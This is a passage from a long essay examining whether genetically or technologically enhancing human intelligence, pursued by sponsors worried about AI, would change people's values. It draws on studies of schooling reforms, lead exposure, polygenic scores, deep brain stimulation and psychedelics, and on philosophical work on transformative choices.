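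The reply, apparently by Benson-Tilsen, accepts much of the objection. It counts strategic competence among several abilities that humanity needs and few people have, such as solving deep philosophical problems, understanding other people's minds, organising large groups, and wisdom. Each requires high intelligence and a lot of some other traits that nobody has identified. A person who has those traits could achieve much more with a higher IQ. Someone who lacks them can compensate with intelligence, but it takes a lot of intelligence and the right ideas to work from. For example, a clever person with no gift for understanding others can still understand them well by thinking very hard.

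He infers that enhancement would still be very valuable, and so would the parenting and intellectual culture that might encourage the other traits. This fits the evidence on myside bias, since looking for the other side's case is a skill that intelligence alone does not seem to provide. But if the rare traits are unknown, a clinic cannot select for them, and the sponsors have to hope that enough enhanced children have them by luck or learn them from somebody.

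### Longer schooling

All the evidence so far compares people who already differed. To find out whether raising someone's intelligence changes their beliefs, researchers need something that raised it in some people but not others, for reasons unrelated to what those people were like. Governments have sometimes provided this by accident when they raised the school-leaving age, because pupils born slightly later had to stay on while very similar pupils born slightly earlier could leave.

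Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, district by district, between 1955 and 1972. Christian Brinch and Taryn Ann Galloway compared the IQ scores of young men from those districts, whom the army later tested, and estimated that each extra year of schooling raised IQ by 3.7 points. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled studies of this kind in 2018 and found an average gain of about 2 points per extra year.

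Similar reforms changed what people believed. Daniel Hungerman studied Canada's compulsory schooling laws and found that an extra year of school made people about 4 percentage points less likely to belong to any religion. Turkey raised compulsory schooling from five years to eight in 1997. Resul Cesur and Naci Mocan found that the extra schooling made women less likely to call themselves religious or to wear a headscarf, but had no clear effect on men.

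In Britain, John Marshall found that people whom the 1947 reform kept in school for an extra year were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote Conservative later in life. He thinks this was because they earned more and so wanted lower taxes. With Charlotte Cavaillé, he found that similar reforms in several western European countries made people less hostile to immigration. So extra schooling seems to have made people more liberal on a social question and more conservative on an economic one, which matches the correlations with intelligence.

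The reforms are unlikely to have reduced religious affiliation mainly by raising intelligence. Two IQ points are 0.13 of a standard deviation. If intelligence caused the whole correlation of −0.14, a gain of that size would lower religiosity by about 0.02 of a standard deviation and lead fewer than one person in a hundred to leave their religion. Even the largest figures above, 3.7 points and a correlation of −0.23, would account for only a little over 2 of Hungerman's 4 percentage points, so something else about school must have caused much of the decline.

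Extra schooling could change beliefs in many ways besides raising IQ. A pupil who stays on has different teachers and friends, learns some science and history, starts work later and earns more once she does. The Turkish reform also replaced religious schooling with secular schooling for some children. If a higher IQ were the cause, it is hard to see why only the women changed. An enhanced child would get the extra ability without any of these other things, so Nora's parents can't learn from the reforms what the ability would do by itself. The reforms are better evidence that where a child goes to school, and with whom, can change what she believes.

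### Less lead

Lead damages children's brains even in small amounts. Until the 1970s most children breathed it in from car exhausts. American children under six had about 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in the late 1970s, and they now have less than one. Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined data on 1,333 children from seven long-running studies and found that children with 30 micrograms per decilitre scored about 7 IQ points lower than those with 2.4, after adjusting for differences such as the mother's IQ. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of the average American alive in 2015 by about 2.6 points.

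Removing lead from petrol was one of the largest programmes of cognitive improvement that governments have carried out, although none of them saw it that way. It reached rich and poor families, whatever the parents believed, and in this respect it resembles the enhancement open to everybody that Benson-Tilsen assumes.

In 2021, Ted Schwaba and colleagues examined lead's effects on personality, using questionnaires from more than 1.5 million people in the United States and Europe. Americans who grew up in counties with more lead in the air were less agreeable and less conscientious as adults. People born after lead levels in their county began to fall were more agreeable and conscientious, and less prone to anxiety and low moods. But younger Americans differ from older ones for many other reasons, which the researchers could not separate from the effect of lead.

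Even if lead did make people less kind and less careful, sponsors could not conclude that whatever raises intelligence also improves character. Lead harms many parts of the brain, including those that control impulses, so it could lower a child's IQ and make her more quarrelsome without either causing the other. A cleaner childhood would then have improved both separately. Nora's parents chose among embryos by a score for intelligence, which would not necessarily improve her temper.

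Cleaner air also prevents damage, which is different from raising a healthy child's intelligence far beyond the usual range. A closer comparison would be between siblings raised in the same home who differed mainly in which genetic variants for intelligence they happened to inherit.

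## Would choosing genes for intelligence also change values?

Siblings inherit different variants from the same parents by chance, so millions of ordinary families already provide something close to this comparison. Researchers in Minnesota have used such families to test whether genes for intelligence affect political beliefs. Their results are relevant to Nora because parents who choose an embryo only for intelligence may unintentionally change the child's temperament or opinions.

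### How choosing one trait changes another

Farmers who bred chickens to grow fast also got chickens with weak legs. Geneticists call this kind of side effect a correlated response to selection. It can happen through pleiotropy, in which one genetic variant affects several traits. For example, a variant that alters how brain cells connect might make a child both quicker at mathematics and more anxious.

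Greater ability can also change a person's outlook. Suppose the variants Nora's parents chose do nothing except make her cleverer. By age ten she often catches her teachers in mistakes, and she grows up less inclined to trust people in authority. Her genes changed her attitude only through her ability and her experience with her teachers, so with better teachers she might have kept her trust.

A genetic correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how far the genetic influences on two traits coincide. Both of these processes produce a genetic correlation, but it can also appear when the variants for one trait have no effect on the other.

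This can result from assortative mating, the tendency to have children with someone who resembles you or has some other particular trait. If intelligent people often married liberals, many of their children would inherit variants for intelligence from one parent and variants for liberal views from the other. After a few generations, people with many variants for one trait would tend to have many for the other, even if no variant affected both.

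Border, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates*, simulated two traits with unrelated genetic effects and a correlation of 0.5 between partners. After three generations, people's true genetic scores for the two traits correlated at 0.24, and a standard method estimated the genetic correlation at 0.44. Real couples usually resemble each other less. But among more than 400,000 British and Danish couples, the resemblance between partners accounted for 74 percent of the variation in estimated genetic correlations. Border and colleagues calculate that partner choice alone could produce about a quarter of the typical genetic correlation in their British data, though this depends on how people chose partners in earlier generations.

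Population structure can mislead in a similar way. Suppose northerners in some country carry a harmless variant more often than southerners because their ancestors did, and the north also has better schools and lower church attendance. A study of the whole country would link the variant to high test scores and weak religious belief, even though putting it into an embryo would change neither.

Comparing siblings removes most of these false signals. A mother might have one copy of a variant for intelligence and, on a different chromosome, one copy of a variant for liberal views. A child who inherits the first is no more likely to inherit the second. Siblings also have the same ancestry and usually the same home. The shared home matters because, as *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (Selzam, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) explains, parents' genes affect the home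 they provide as well as the variants they pass on.

A couple choosing among their own embryos are choosing among siblings, so published genetic correlations probably overstate the side effects for their child. However, researchers usually build polygenic scores by comparing unrelated people. If clever people have been marrying liberals, variants that affect only political views will appear to raise intelligence slightly, and some will end up in the score. Nora's parents could then have chosen a few variants for liberal views that did nothing for her intelligence.

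Scores for education seem especially prone to these errors. *Genetic similarity between relatives provides evidence on the presence and history* reports a correlation between partners' scores of 0.14 for education and only 0.04 for intelligence, although a weak score makes partners look less alike than they are. In *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction*, differences in score correlated with differences in schooling at 0.256 for unrelated pairs and 0.089 for siblings. A company that added education data to strengthen its intelligence score would also add more of these errors.

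### How far would a gain of 30 IQ points move another trait?

Geneticists estimate the size of a correlated response with a short formula. If Y is the other trait, then

change in Y, in standard deviations = g × r × h

Here, r is the genetic correlation between intelligence and Y, and h is the square root of Y's heritability. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in Y that genetic differences account for. The last term, g, is the rise in the child's genetic value for intelligence, which is the part of intelligence that comes from genes. It is measured in standard deviations of that part alone.

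The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people gain 30 IQ points, which is two ordinary standard deviations. If the heritability of intelligence is 0.5, one genetic standard deviation is 15 × √0.5, or about 10.6 points, so g is 30 / 10.6, or about 2.83. Suppose also that Y is coldness towards other people, and that it has a genetic correlation of 0.2 with intelligence and a heritability of 0.3. Then h is √0.3, or about 0.55, and coldness rises by 2.83 × 0.2 × 0.55, or about 0.31 standard deviations.

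| Share of people colder than this level | No enhancement | Gain of 30 IQ points | Gain of 105 IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present average | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| 1 standard deviation above it | 16% | 25% | 53% |
| 2 standard deviations above it | 2.3% | 4.5% | 18% |
| 3 standard deviations above it | 0.13% | 0.36% | 2.8% |

Nobody would notice a shift of 0.31 standard deviations in one child. In a large cohort, though, the share of very cold people would double, and the share at the most extreme level would nearly triple, from about 13 in 10,000 to about 36. If the genetic correlation were −0.2, the cohort would be warmer than average and contain fewer such people.

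The last column applies the same formula to Benson-Tilsen's goal of raising IQ by seven standard deviations, but it isn't a forecast. People with an IQ of 130 today mostly owe it to a mixture of genes and favourable circumstances. If heritability is 0.5, their genetic value is on average only 1.4 genetic standard deviations above the mean. A child whose genes alone added 30 points to an average IQ would be 2.83 genetic standard deviations above the mean. About one person in 430 is at least that high, so researchers could find adults to study. A gain of seven standard deviations in IQ would require a genetic value 9.9 genetic standard deviations above the mean, and nobody has ever been near that.

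The formula assumes that Y keeps changing in a straight line, which is doubtful so far outside the observed range. The genetic correlation is an average over many variants in people who carry an ordinary mix of them, and it could be different in a genome that contained nearly all the variants for high intelligence. Effects that work through ability may also level off. For example, if Nora distrusts authority because she catches her teachers' mistakes, her distrust may stop growing once she is able to catch them all.

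Evolution gives another reason to expect side effects. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen discusses Algernon's law, the principle that if evolution could have made a change to the human brain and didn't, the change probably wouldn't have left people with more descendants. Genes for much higher intelligence may therefore have drawbacks, possibly including changes in temperament. Benson-Tilsen thinks there are ways around this. Some past drawbacks, such as a brain that uses more energy, hardly matter to people with plenty of food, and parents may value intelligence more than having many descendants. He adds that parents could choose genes for exceptional health and sanity, though Millidge's doubts about choosing genes for good character would apply to these too.

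### The Minnesota families

*Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 300 families who had joined a research project between 1998 and 2003. The parents had raised biological children, adopted children, or both. Most of the adopted children came from South Korea. The children took an IQ test at an average age of about 15 and answered questions about politics at about 32. There were 82 pairs of biological siblings, 96 pairs of adopted siblings and 35 pairs with one of each.

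The questions covered authoritarianism, social liberalism, egalitarianism and economic views. To measure authoritarianism, for example, the researchers asked whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues for children to learn. They combined the four scales into a composite score, with higher scores meaning more left-wing views. They also asked people to rate themselves from conservative to liberal, and measured religiousness separately.

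They first compared siblings by measured IQ. A sibling whose IQ was 15 points higher was on average 0.26 standard deviations further left on the composite, 0.35 lower in authoritarianism and 0.28 higher in social liberalism. Across the whole sample, the same IQ difference went with a difference of 0.35 standard deviations on the composite. So the home a person grew up in may explain part of the link between IQ and politics, but probably not most of it. The results for authoritarianism and social liberalism remained after the researchers adjusted for education and income.

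Siblings with different IQs may also have had different experiences. For example, an inspiring teacher might have raised one sibling's test score and changed her politics. Such experiences don't change a child's DNA, so the researchers ran a second test with polygenic scores. For biological children, this test adjusted for the parents' average score instead of comparing siblings directly, so the remaining differences came from which variants each child happened to inherit. The Korean adoptees provided a similar natural experiment, because agencies had placed them with families more or less at random.

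Among participants of European ancestry, a genetic score one standard deviation higher went with an IQ 0.30 standard deviations higher and political views 0.18 standard deviations further left. Mendelian randomisation divides the second number by the first to estimate how far politics would move if genes raised IQ by one standard deviation. Across all participants, it estimated a shift of 0.54 standard deviations to the left on the political composite and a fall of 0.67 in authoritarianism.

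Those estimates are about twice as large as the ones from measured IQ and are probably too large. If the true effect were 0.3, the test on the composite would have had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting it, and significant results from such weak tests tend to be overestimates. None of the results from this method was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for education and income.

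The method also assumes that the variants affect politics only through intelligence. The algebra in the supplement by Edwards and colleagues implies that if some variants affect politics directly, dividing by 0.30 more than triples that direct effect. A direct effect of only 0.08 would turn a true effect of 0.26 into an estimate of about 0.53. Edwards and colleagues also warn that marriages between intelligent people and liberals could have biased the score.

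The score for education gave similar results. A score one standard deviation higher went with views 0.19 further left on the composite, after the researchers controlled for the parents' scores. Edwards and colleagues also cite earlier work in Sweden. Ahlskog and Oskarsson compared around 700 siblings and found that the link between IQ and political views was about as strong within families as between them. In a larger sample, Ahlskog found that a polygenic score for education predicted social views within families, with an effect of 0.14.

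If the sibling comparison is right and the trend continues, a gain of 30 IQ points would lower authoritarianism by about 0.7 standard deviations. About three quarters of enhanced people would then be less authoritarian than the average person today. The few points that embryo screening might add now would lower it by less than a tenth of a standard deviation in most cases. A large cohort might therefore be noticeably less willing to accept a claim just because someone in charge, including a sponsor, had made it.

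Psychologists find a link between IQ and religiousness in the general population, but within these families the effect of IQ on religiousness was close to zero for both adopted and biological siblings. The margin of error was large enough that the true correlation could still be −0.14, so this is only weak evidence that the link comes from differences between homes.

In Minnesota, the more intelligent participants were more left-wing on economic questions, the opposite of the slight trend that Jedinger and Burger had found. Edwards and colleagues speculate that the link had changed by the time of their survey, between 2017 and 2023. Educated people had been moving to left-wing parties over social issues, and may have adopted their new allies' economic views. The Minnesota result could also be a fluke. But if the explanation is right, people of the same ability came to hold different economic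 opinions because they had joined a different political side.

### Patience, kindness and mental illness

Values depend on temperament as well as politics. Demange, Malanchini and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the genetic architecture of noncognitive skills using GWAS-by-subtraction*, used two large genetic studies, one of education in 1.1 million people and one of cognitive performance in about 258,000. From the genetic influences on education they subtracted those on cognitive performance. The remainder, which they called non-cognitive, made up 57 percent of the genetic variance in education. It covers other things that help people stay in school, such as curiosity and persistence. They then estimated how strongly each part was genetically correlated with other traits:

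| Trait | Cognitive part | Non-cognitive part |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks | −0.35 | +0.10 |
| Preferring a small reward now to a larger one later | −0.35 | −0.52 |
| Agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion | −0.12 to −0.25 | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.22 | +0.26 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.07 | +0.27 |
| Obsessive–compulsive disorder | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| Anorexia | +0.08 | +0.26 |
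| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | −0.37 | −0.37 |

Sponsors would welcome some of these associations. Genes for cognitive performance are associated with patience, caution and a lower risk of schizophrenia. Patience and caution would be useful in someone deciding whether to build a dangerous machine. One of the two figures of −0.35 may be a misprint, because the article also gives them identical standard errors.

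A gain of 30 IQ points would lower agreeableness by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations under the invented heritabilities from the earlier example. This result is less welcome, because agreeableness, which covers politeness and compassion, is the trait in the table closest to the ordinary human concern that Nora's parents most want her to have. But people rate their own agreeableness on questionnaires, and someone who enjoys an argument can score low and still care whether strangers die. The correlations behind this estimate also come from unrelated people, so partner choice and ancestry may have inflated them.

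Several rows have opposite signs, so it matters which score a clinic uses. If a company relied heavily on education data, it would also select for the non-cognitive part, and might raise the risk of bipolar disorder while making children a little more agreeable. But the two parts are not perfectly separated. As *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* explains, the study of cognitive performance relied on one short test, so some ability probably remained in the non-cognitive part, which still had a genetic correlation of 0.31 with childhood IQ.

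The kind of intelligence test also matters. *Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders* found that openness, which includes intellectual curiosity, has strong genetic links with accumulated knowledge but minimal ones with the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Parents who chose genes using a score based on vocabulary might therefore get a more curious child than parents who used one based on puzzles. Genes for general ability also seem to go with slightly fewer unpleasant feelings, but not with more pleasant ones. *Genome-wide association study of positive and negative affect reveals shared genetic architecture* found genetic correlations of −0.19 with unpleasant feelings and −0.06 with pleasant ones, and the second could easily have been chance.

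Much of temperament depends on influences other than genes. In *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality*, Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues (2026) combined data from 46 groups of participants, with between 611,037 and 1.14 million people for each trait, and found 1,260 variants linked to personality. The common variants they measured accounted for only 7.4 to 10.6 percent of the variation in each trait, according to Nature Asia. Rarer variants probably add to this, since twin studies usually give higher figures for genetic influence.

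### Could genes carry a belief about AI?

Choosing genes for intelligence could plausibly make a cohort somewhat more patient, less deferential and perhaps less agreeable. None of these traits includes an opinion about AI. A child born in 1500 with Nora's genome would have had no view on whether a machine could share human aims.

Her dispositions could still affect how she responds to the arguments. A patient woman may care more about what happens in fifty years, and so take a distant danger more seriously. But she may also decide that a fifty-year effort to cure malaria is a better use of her time. An open-minded woman is more likely to listen both to her parents' unusual theory and to its critics.

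Opinions can change much faster than genes. Edwards and colleagues mention that support for price controls among Republican activists in the United States rose from 37 percent to 82 percent after Richard Nixon, a Republican president, introduced them. In two analyses that pooled studies of intelligence and politics, one by Onraet and one by Jedinger and Burger, more than 90 percent of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The effect of intelligence on politics may therefore depend a good deal on where and when people live.

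A movement could try to get round this by building a polygenic score for the belief itself. Suppose a company asks a million people in 2026 whether advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, reads their DNA, and finds the variants that are more common among those who say yes. Some variants would reflect curiosity or anxiety, and others years of schooling or whom people's grandparents had married. The score might predict fairly well who would have agreed in 2026. But if fear of AI has become the official view by 2052, repeated by every schoolteacher, variants that once made people willing to entertain a strange idea might now make them doubt a conventional one. Parents who had chosen an embryo for a high score could then have a child who doubts the belief they selected for.

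## Do a person's values survive the enhancement of their own mind?

Nora's genes were fixed before she wanted or believed anything, but an adult who is enhanced already has values they could lose. Suppose that in 2052 a clinic offers Nora's mother, Ellen, an implant that would make her as intelligent as her daughter. Ellen loves her husband, rereads Jane Austen every winter, and has spent thirty years worrying about AI alignment. She would like to work on it herself. Would she still want to after getting the implant?

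### Choosing to become someone else

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a one-time offer to become a vampire. All your friends have already accepted. They say that life has a meaning it never had before, that they would never go back, and that they can't explain why to a mere human. Their advice is hard to use because they now have the preferences of vampires.

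Paul describes two ways an experience can be transformative. It can teach you something you could not have learned without it. For example, you can't say whether you prefer durian, a pungent Asian fruit, to pineapple until you have tasted durian. An experience can also change what you care about. Becoming a parent often does both, and so might a cochlear implant for a man who was born deaf and has built his life around the Deaf community. Paul thinks people can't choose such experiences by imagining how they would feel. They could rely on statistics about how other people responded, but she finds this unsatisfying for such a personal decision. She suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover who they will become.

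That advice suits someone choosing how to live, but Ellen wants the implant so that she can help prevent a disaster. She doesn't need to know what it will be like, any more than a firefighter needs to know how a burning house will feel, but she does need to know whether she will still care about the people at risk. Statistics about earlier patients would be the evidence she needs, but none will exist for the first patients.

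Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a way to decide when your values may change. He became interested in the problem after struggling for more than ten years over whether to adopt a child. He suggests treating your selves at different times as a group whose members disagree, and taking a weighted average of how much each would value an option. With one present self and one later self, this is

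value of an option = (weight of present self × its score) + (weight of later self × its score)

where the weights add up to 1. In this example the scores are invented. If Ellen declines the implant she stays as she is, and both selves score her life at 7, so the average is 7. If she accepts, she expects to lose interest in her marriage and live for mathematics. Her present self scores that life at 4 and her later self at 10. With equal weights the average is again 7, and she has no reason to prefer either option. If her later self gets a weight of only 0.3, accepting scores 5.8 and she should decline.

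If the implant would make Ellen so devoted to mathematics that her later self scored the life at 20, accepting would score 8.8 with a weight of 0.3. A later self could then make accepting the better choice just by being fanatical. Pettigrew avoids this by letting a self's weight fall as its values move further from the present ones. If the weight fell to 0.1, accepting would score 5.6, and Ellen should still decline.

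The method requires both selves to score lives on the same scale, which is hard if one of them has pleasures the other has never felt. Ellen also can't use it to predict what the implant will do to her. But it explains why she shouldn't accept the implant simply because she would be glad afterwards. Pettigrew says this reasoning leaves out what she values now and makes the wrong comparison between later selves.

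He illustrates the second mistake with two pills. One makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The other makes you hate them both, but hate chocolate slightly less. You can have the first pill followed by sorbet or the second followed by chocolate. If you choose the first option, you will wish you had chocolate, and if you choose the second, you will be glad you have chocolate rather than sorbet. But the first option is obviously better, because you will love what you eat.

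Sponsors could make a similar mistake by asking enhanced people whether they approve of their new values. In later work on nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented, Pettigrew discusses people who approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Enhanced people could likewise all be content even if their values had changed a great deal. Ellen's approval before the operation, based on a good description of what she would become, would be better evidence, though it is much harder to get.

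### Agar's argument against radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks people like Ellen should refuse. He accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans, but rejects radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond that. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) quotes both definitions. By this standard, raising an average person's IQ to 145 is moderate, and Benson-Tilsen's goal of seven standard deviations is radical.

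In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) argues that many of the things we care about most depend on our having human-level abilities. We read Austen for what she tells us about human beings, and we love our families in distinctively human ways. A radically enhanced person might find these things trivial. Agar doesn't claim that such a person would be inferior. He says there is also nothing objectively inferior about being a chimpanzee, but becoming one would be a mistake for him, given his values.

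Children also lose many of their interests when they grow up, and nobody thinks they should stay children. Agar replies that children generally want to become adults, so it makes sense to judge their choices partly by what their adult selves will want. An adult who does not expect to be enhanced has no similar reason to accept the judgment of an imaginary superior self who finds her marriage worthless. He also does not think that making the change gradually would help, since dementia usually comes on gradually and people still try to prevent it.

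Davies (2016), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, considers how enhancement might affect a married couple. If only Ellen is enhanced, she may tire of everything she and her husband enjoy together. If both are enhanced, Agar expects their interests to diverge, but Davies sees little reason to expect this. Someone who loves Bach might move on to music that we can't imagine, but she would probably still love music, and so might her husband. Even if he were not enhanced, they could share food, sex, travel and conversation, as long as she had other uses for her intelligence.

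Davies still thinks the risk to close relationships is real, though a large enough benefit could outweigh it. He also thinks Agar's argument should concern the values a particular person holds dear, whether or not they are typical of humans. A young radical could reasonably dread becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, even though she would still be entirely human. This version of the argument also applies to moderate enhancement, because Ellen could stay well within the human range and still lose the one concern that led her to have the operation.

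In *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007), a pair of letters replying to an earlier article by Agar, Nick Bostrom argues that fulfilling our present values may require greater abilities than we have. We value health, for example, but our bodies can't stay healthy indefinitely. Ellen could say that she wants alignment solved and isn't clever enough to solve it. This gives her a good reason to want the ability, but it doesn't show that she would still want to solve the problem once she had it. In the other letter, James Hughes, who also favours enhancement, asks whether it would be acceptable for some enhanced people to remove all their fellow-feeling for ordinary humans.

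Agar makes an exception for cases where having radically enhanced children is the only way to avoid an apocalypse. He says people should then have them. His argument was about what is good for the person making the choice, and a disaster would change that. But the exception depends on the enhanced wanting to prevent the apocalypse. If Agar is right that they would lose interest in most of what humans value, sponsors can't assume they would still care about human survival.

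Blackford thinks Agar makes too much of changes in values, since people go through them all the time. They become doctors, soldiers and parents, knowing roughly how such people differ from themselves, and most of us already value some openness to change. But a medical student can watch older doctors, while there are no radically enhanced people to watch yet. Blackford therefore recommends starting with moderate enhancements and pausing after each one to assess the results. Ellen would then have some role models, though they would be only moderately enhanced.

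### Electrodes in the brain

No implant or drug now available produces a large gain in intelligence, so the nearest evidence comes from treatments that change something else about an adult's brain. Ellen can learn from this evidence how easily a physical change in the brain alters what a person wants, but not what greater intelligence would do to her.

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes far inside the brain and connect them to a battery-powered device in the chest, usually to relieve the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. The treatment does not make patients cleverer. In 2006, Thomas Parsons and colleagues pooled studies of more than 600 patients and found small declines in some mental abilities and a larger decline in how quickly patients could produce words.

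Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch man who had deep brain stimulation for obsessive–compulsive disorder and, some months later, developed a passion for Johnny Cash. He had never been very interested in music before, and his favourites had been Dutch songs, the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to those favourites.

In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported a more serious case. A 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease became manic under stimulation, and his reckless spending left him in debt. Without stimulation he was calm and mentally competent, but could not leave his bed. His doctors asked him to choose while the device was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

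This is close to the test for value drift, because the unaltered man could judge what the device did to him. He accepted it, but presumably because he wanted to move, not because he admired the values he had when manic. If Ellen agreed to an implant after hearing exactly how it would change her, she too might be accepting a loss to get something she wanted more.

Frederic Gilbert and colleagues questioned how common such changes are in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018). They searched more than 1,500 articles and found that philosophers and ethicists increasingly wrote as if stimulation changed people's personality or sense of self, but few studies had gathered first-hand evidence of this. Much of the evidence consisted of single cases. They still consider the possibility a serious ethical concern and call for better ways to measure such changes.

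A single case can show that a change is possible, especially if the change stops when the current is turned off and returns when it is turned back on, but not how often it happens. Doctors are also more likely to write about a patient who suddenly loves Johnny Cash than about one who stays the same. Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can change behaviour too. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues examined 3,090 patients and found compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sexual behaviour in 17 percent of those taking a dopamine agonist, a drug that imitates the brain chemical dopamine, and in 7 percent of the others. That difference is better evidence than any one case that changing the brain's chemistry can change what people want, though most patients on the drugs had none of these compulsions.

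### Psychedelics and stimulants

People often say that a psychedelic drug transformed their view of the world. Sandeep Nayak and Roland Griffiths surveyed 1,606 people who reported a psychedelic experience that had changed their beliefs. Of these, 26 percent said they had thought plants were conscious before the experience, and 61 percent said they thought so afterwards. But the survey only included people who said their beliefs had changed, and it relied on their memory of what they used to think.

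A better method is to question people before they take the drug. Nayak and colleagues did this with 657 people who planned to use psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, and again found that people became more inclined to see minds in other things. But their belief in God and other metaphysical beliefs, such as whether mind and body are separate, changed little or not at all. Christopher Timmermann and colleagues, however, followed people attending psychedelic ceremonies and found that they moved away from the view that everything is physical. The size of the effect may therefore depend on the setting and on who chooses to take part.

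The evidence on personality is also mixed. In 2011 Katherine MacLean and colleagues found that volunteers who had a mystical experience on psilocybin became more open to new ideas and experiences, and were still more open over a year later. Yasmin Schmid and Matthias Liechti gave LSD to 16 healthy people and found no change in personality a year later, even though most of them rated the experience among the most meaningful of their lives. An experience can evidently feel profound without changing a person in ways a questionnaire detects. If Ellen felt transformed after her operation, her values might still be much the same, and they could also change without her feeling transformed.

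Stimulants come closer to cognitive enhancement, because healthy people take them to think better. Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled the experiments in 2020 and found average gains of about 0.2 standard deviations from methylphenidate (Ritalin) and 0.1 from modafinil, and no clear gain from amphetamine. On an IQ scale, 0.2 would be about 3 points, and the effect lasts only while the drug is active. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues tested all three drugs on volunteers solving a hard puzzle and found that the drugs made them try harder but work less effectively.

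Stimulants affect what people feel like doing. Volkow and colleagues found that methylphenidate made arithmetic problems more interesting to the 16 people who took it. If a brain implant had a similar effect, Ellen might keep every belief she had about AI but find capabilities research more absorbing. But nobody has shown that finding arithmetic interesting for a few hours leads to a lasting change in values.

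### Differences between the routes

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* dismisses psychedelics and brain-boosting drugs as ways to gain much intelligence. The methods it takes more seriously could affect an existing person's values in different ways.

Gene editing would leave an adult's memories and relationships in place and change her cells only slightly. Much of her brain has already developed, which limits the benefits of editing and might also limit the harm to her values. But a doctor probably could not change millions of edited brain cells all back. Electrodes are easier to switch off, as the Dutch patients show, but that would not undo what Ellen had learned while they were on or revive the neurons that the electrodes had killed.

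Linking Ellen's brain to another person's raises a different problem, because her thoughts would partly depend on that person's. Benson-Tilsen also mentions signalling molecules that might restore an adult's childhood capacity to learn, though he admits that nobody knows what the harmful effects would be. An adult who could learn like a child might also become as impressionable as one, and take on the values of whoever was around her during the treatment.

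He sees by far the most potential for value drift in brain emulation, because an emulation has to reproduce every part of a human brain, while all the other methods modify a working one. He is most concerned about the structures beneath the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, because they have a great deal to do with values. The hypothalamus, for example, helps to control hunger, sex and the care of the young. These structures are also more physiologically varied than the cortex, so modeling them accurately would take substantially more work. A team that mainly wanted a clever emulation might get the cortex right first and accept a rough version of everything below it.

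The second problem is how the builders would fill in what they did not understand. Benson-Tilsen expects them to copy as much as possible and then adjust the details until the emulation works. Ordinary childhood would not have shaped those details. Suppose the builders tested the copy of Ellen on mathematics and conversation, and changed any setting that gave poor results. They would notice if she couldn't do algebra, but they might not notice if she no longer minded the thought of Nora dying, because she would remember what a loving mother says and could still say it.

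An emulation's builders could record everything it did, save earlier versions, and run two copies that differed in only one respect, none of which is possible with a living brain. So although emulation is the route most likely to change a person's values, it is also the one where people could look most closely for the change. But comparing an emulation with a saved copy is only a good test if the first emulation reproduced the original brain faithfully, and the structures most likely to be wrong are the ones the comparison is meant to check.

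### Can people steer their own values?

A more hopeful view is that an enhanced person would notice her values changing and correct them herself. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues that people can control their own drift better than AI companies can control future AIs, because people have some access to their own minds. Few people try to control their drift, and even fewer know much about how the brain produces motives. The essay predicts that both the effort and the knowledge would improve with intelligence, so a smarter person would understand herself better and keep her values more stable. For implants that link the brain to an artificial network, it suggests converting the network's signals back into ordinary brain activity every few steps, so that the person could keep examining her own thoughts.

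The essay calls a person's values stable if she would be likely to use her power to secure time for humanity to reflect on what it wants, while changing human culture as little as possible. She need not keep every preference, so Ellen could meet this standard and still leave her husband.

The essay also describes how self-correction can fail. A depressed woman may want to enjoy what she used to enjoy but be unable to. Some failures, such as an addiction to pleasure, would make a person less capable and so less dangerous. The essay presents changes that leave ability intact, such as reduced empathy for outsiders, as more worrying. A superb mathematician could lose her concern for strangers without her work suffering.

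A real case shows that understanding a compulsion can do little to stop it. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to relieve chronic pain. It also gave her erotic sensations, and she came to use it all day, neglecting her family and her own hygiene. She knew what was happening to her, and at times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, but she soon demanded it back.

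Other people don't notice changes at all. In a 2012 experiment, Lars Hall and colleagues had people fill in a survey about moral questions, then secretly reversed the meaning of some of their answers. When the participants read their answers back, 69 percent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many argued for it. Irena Ilieva and colleagues found that amphetamine hardly improved people's performance but made them believe that it had. When Richard West and colleagues asked students how biased they were compared with others, the more intelligent students were no better at seeing their own biases. These results give no sign that introspection improves with intelligence within the present human range, though it might be much better in a mind far beyond that range.

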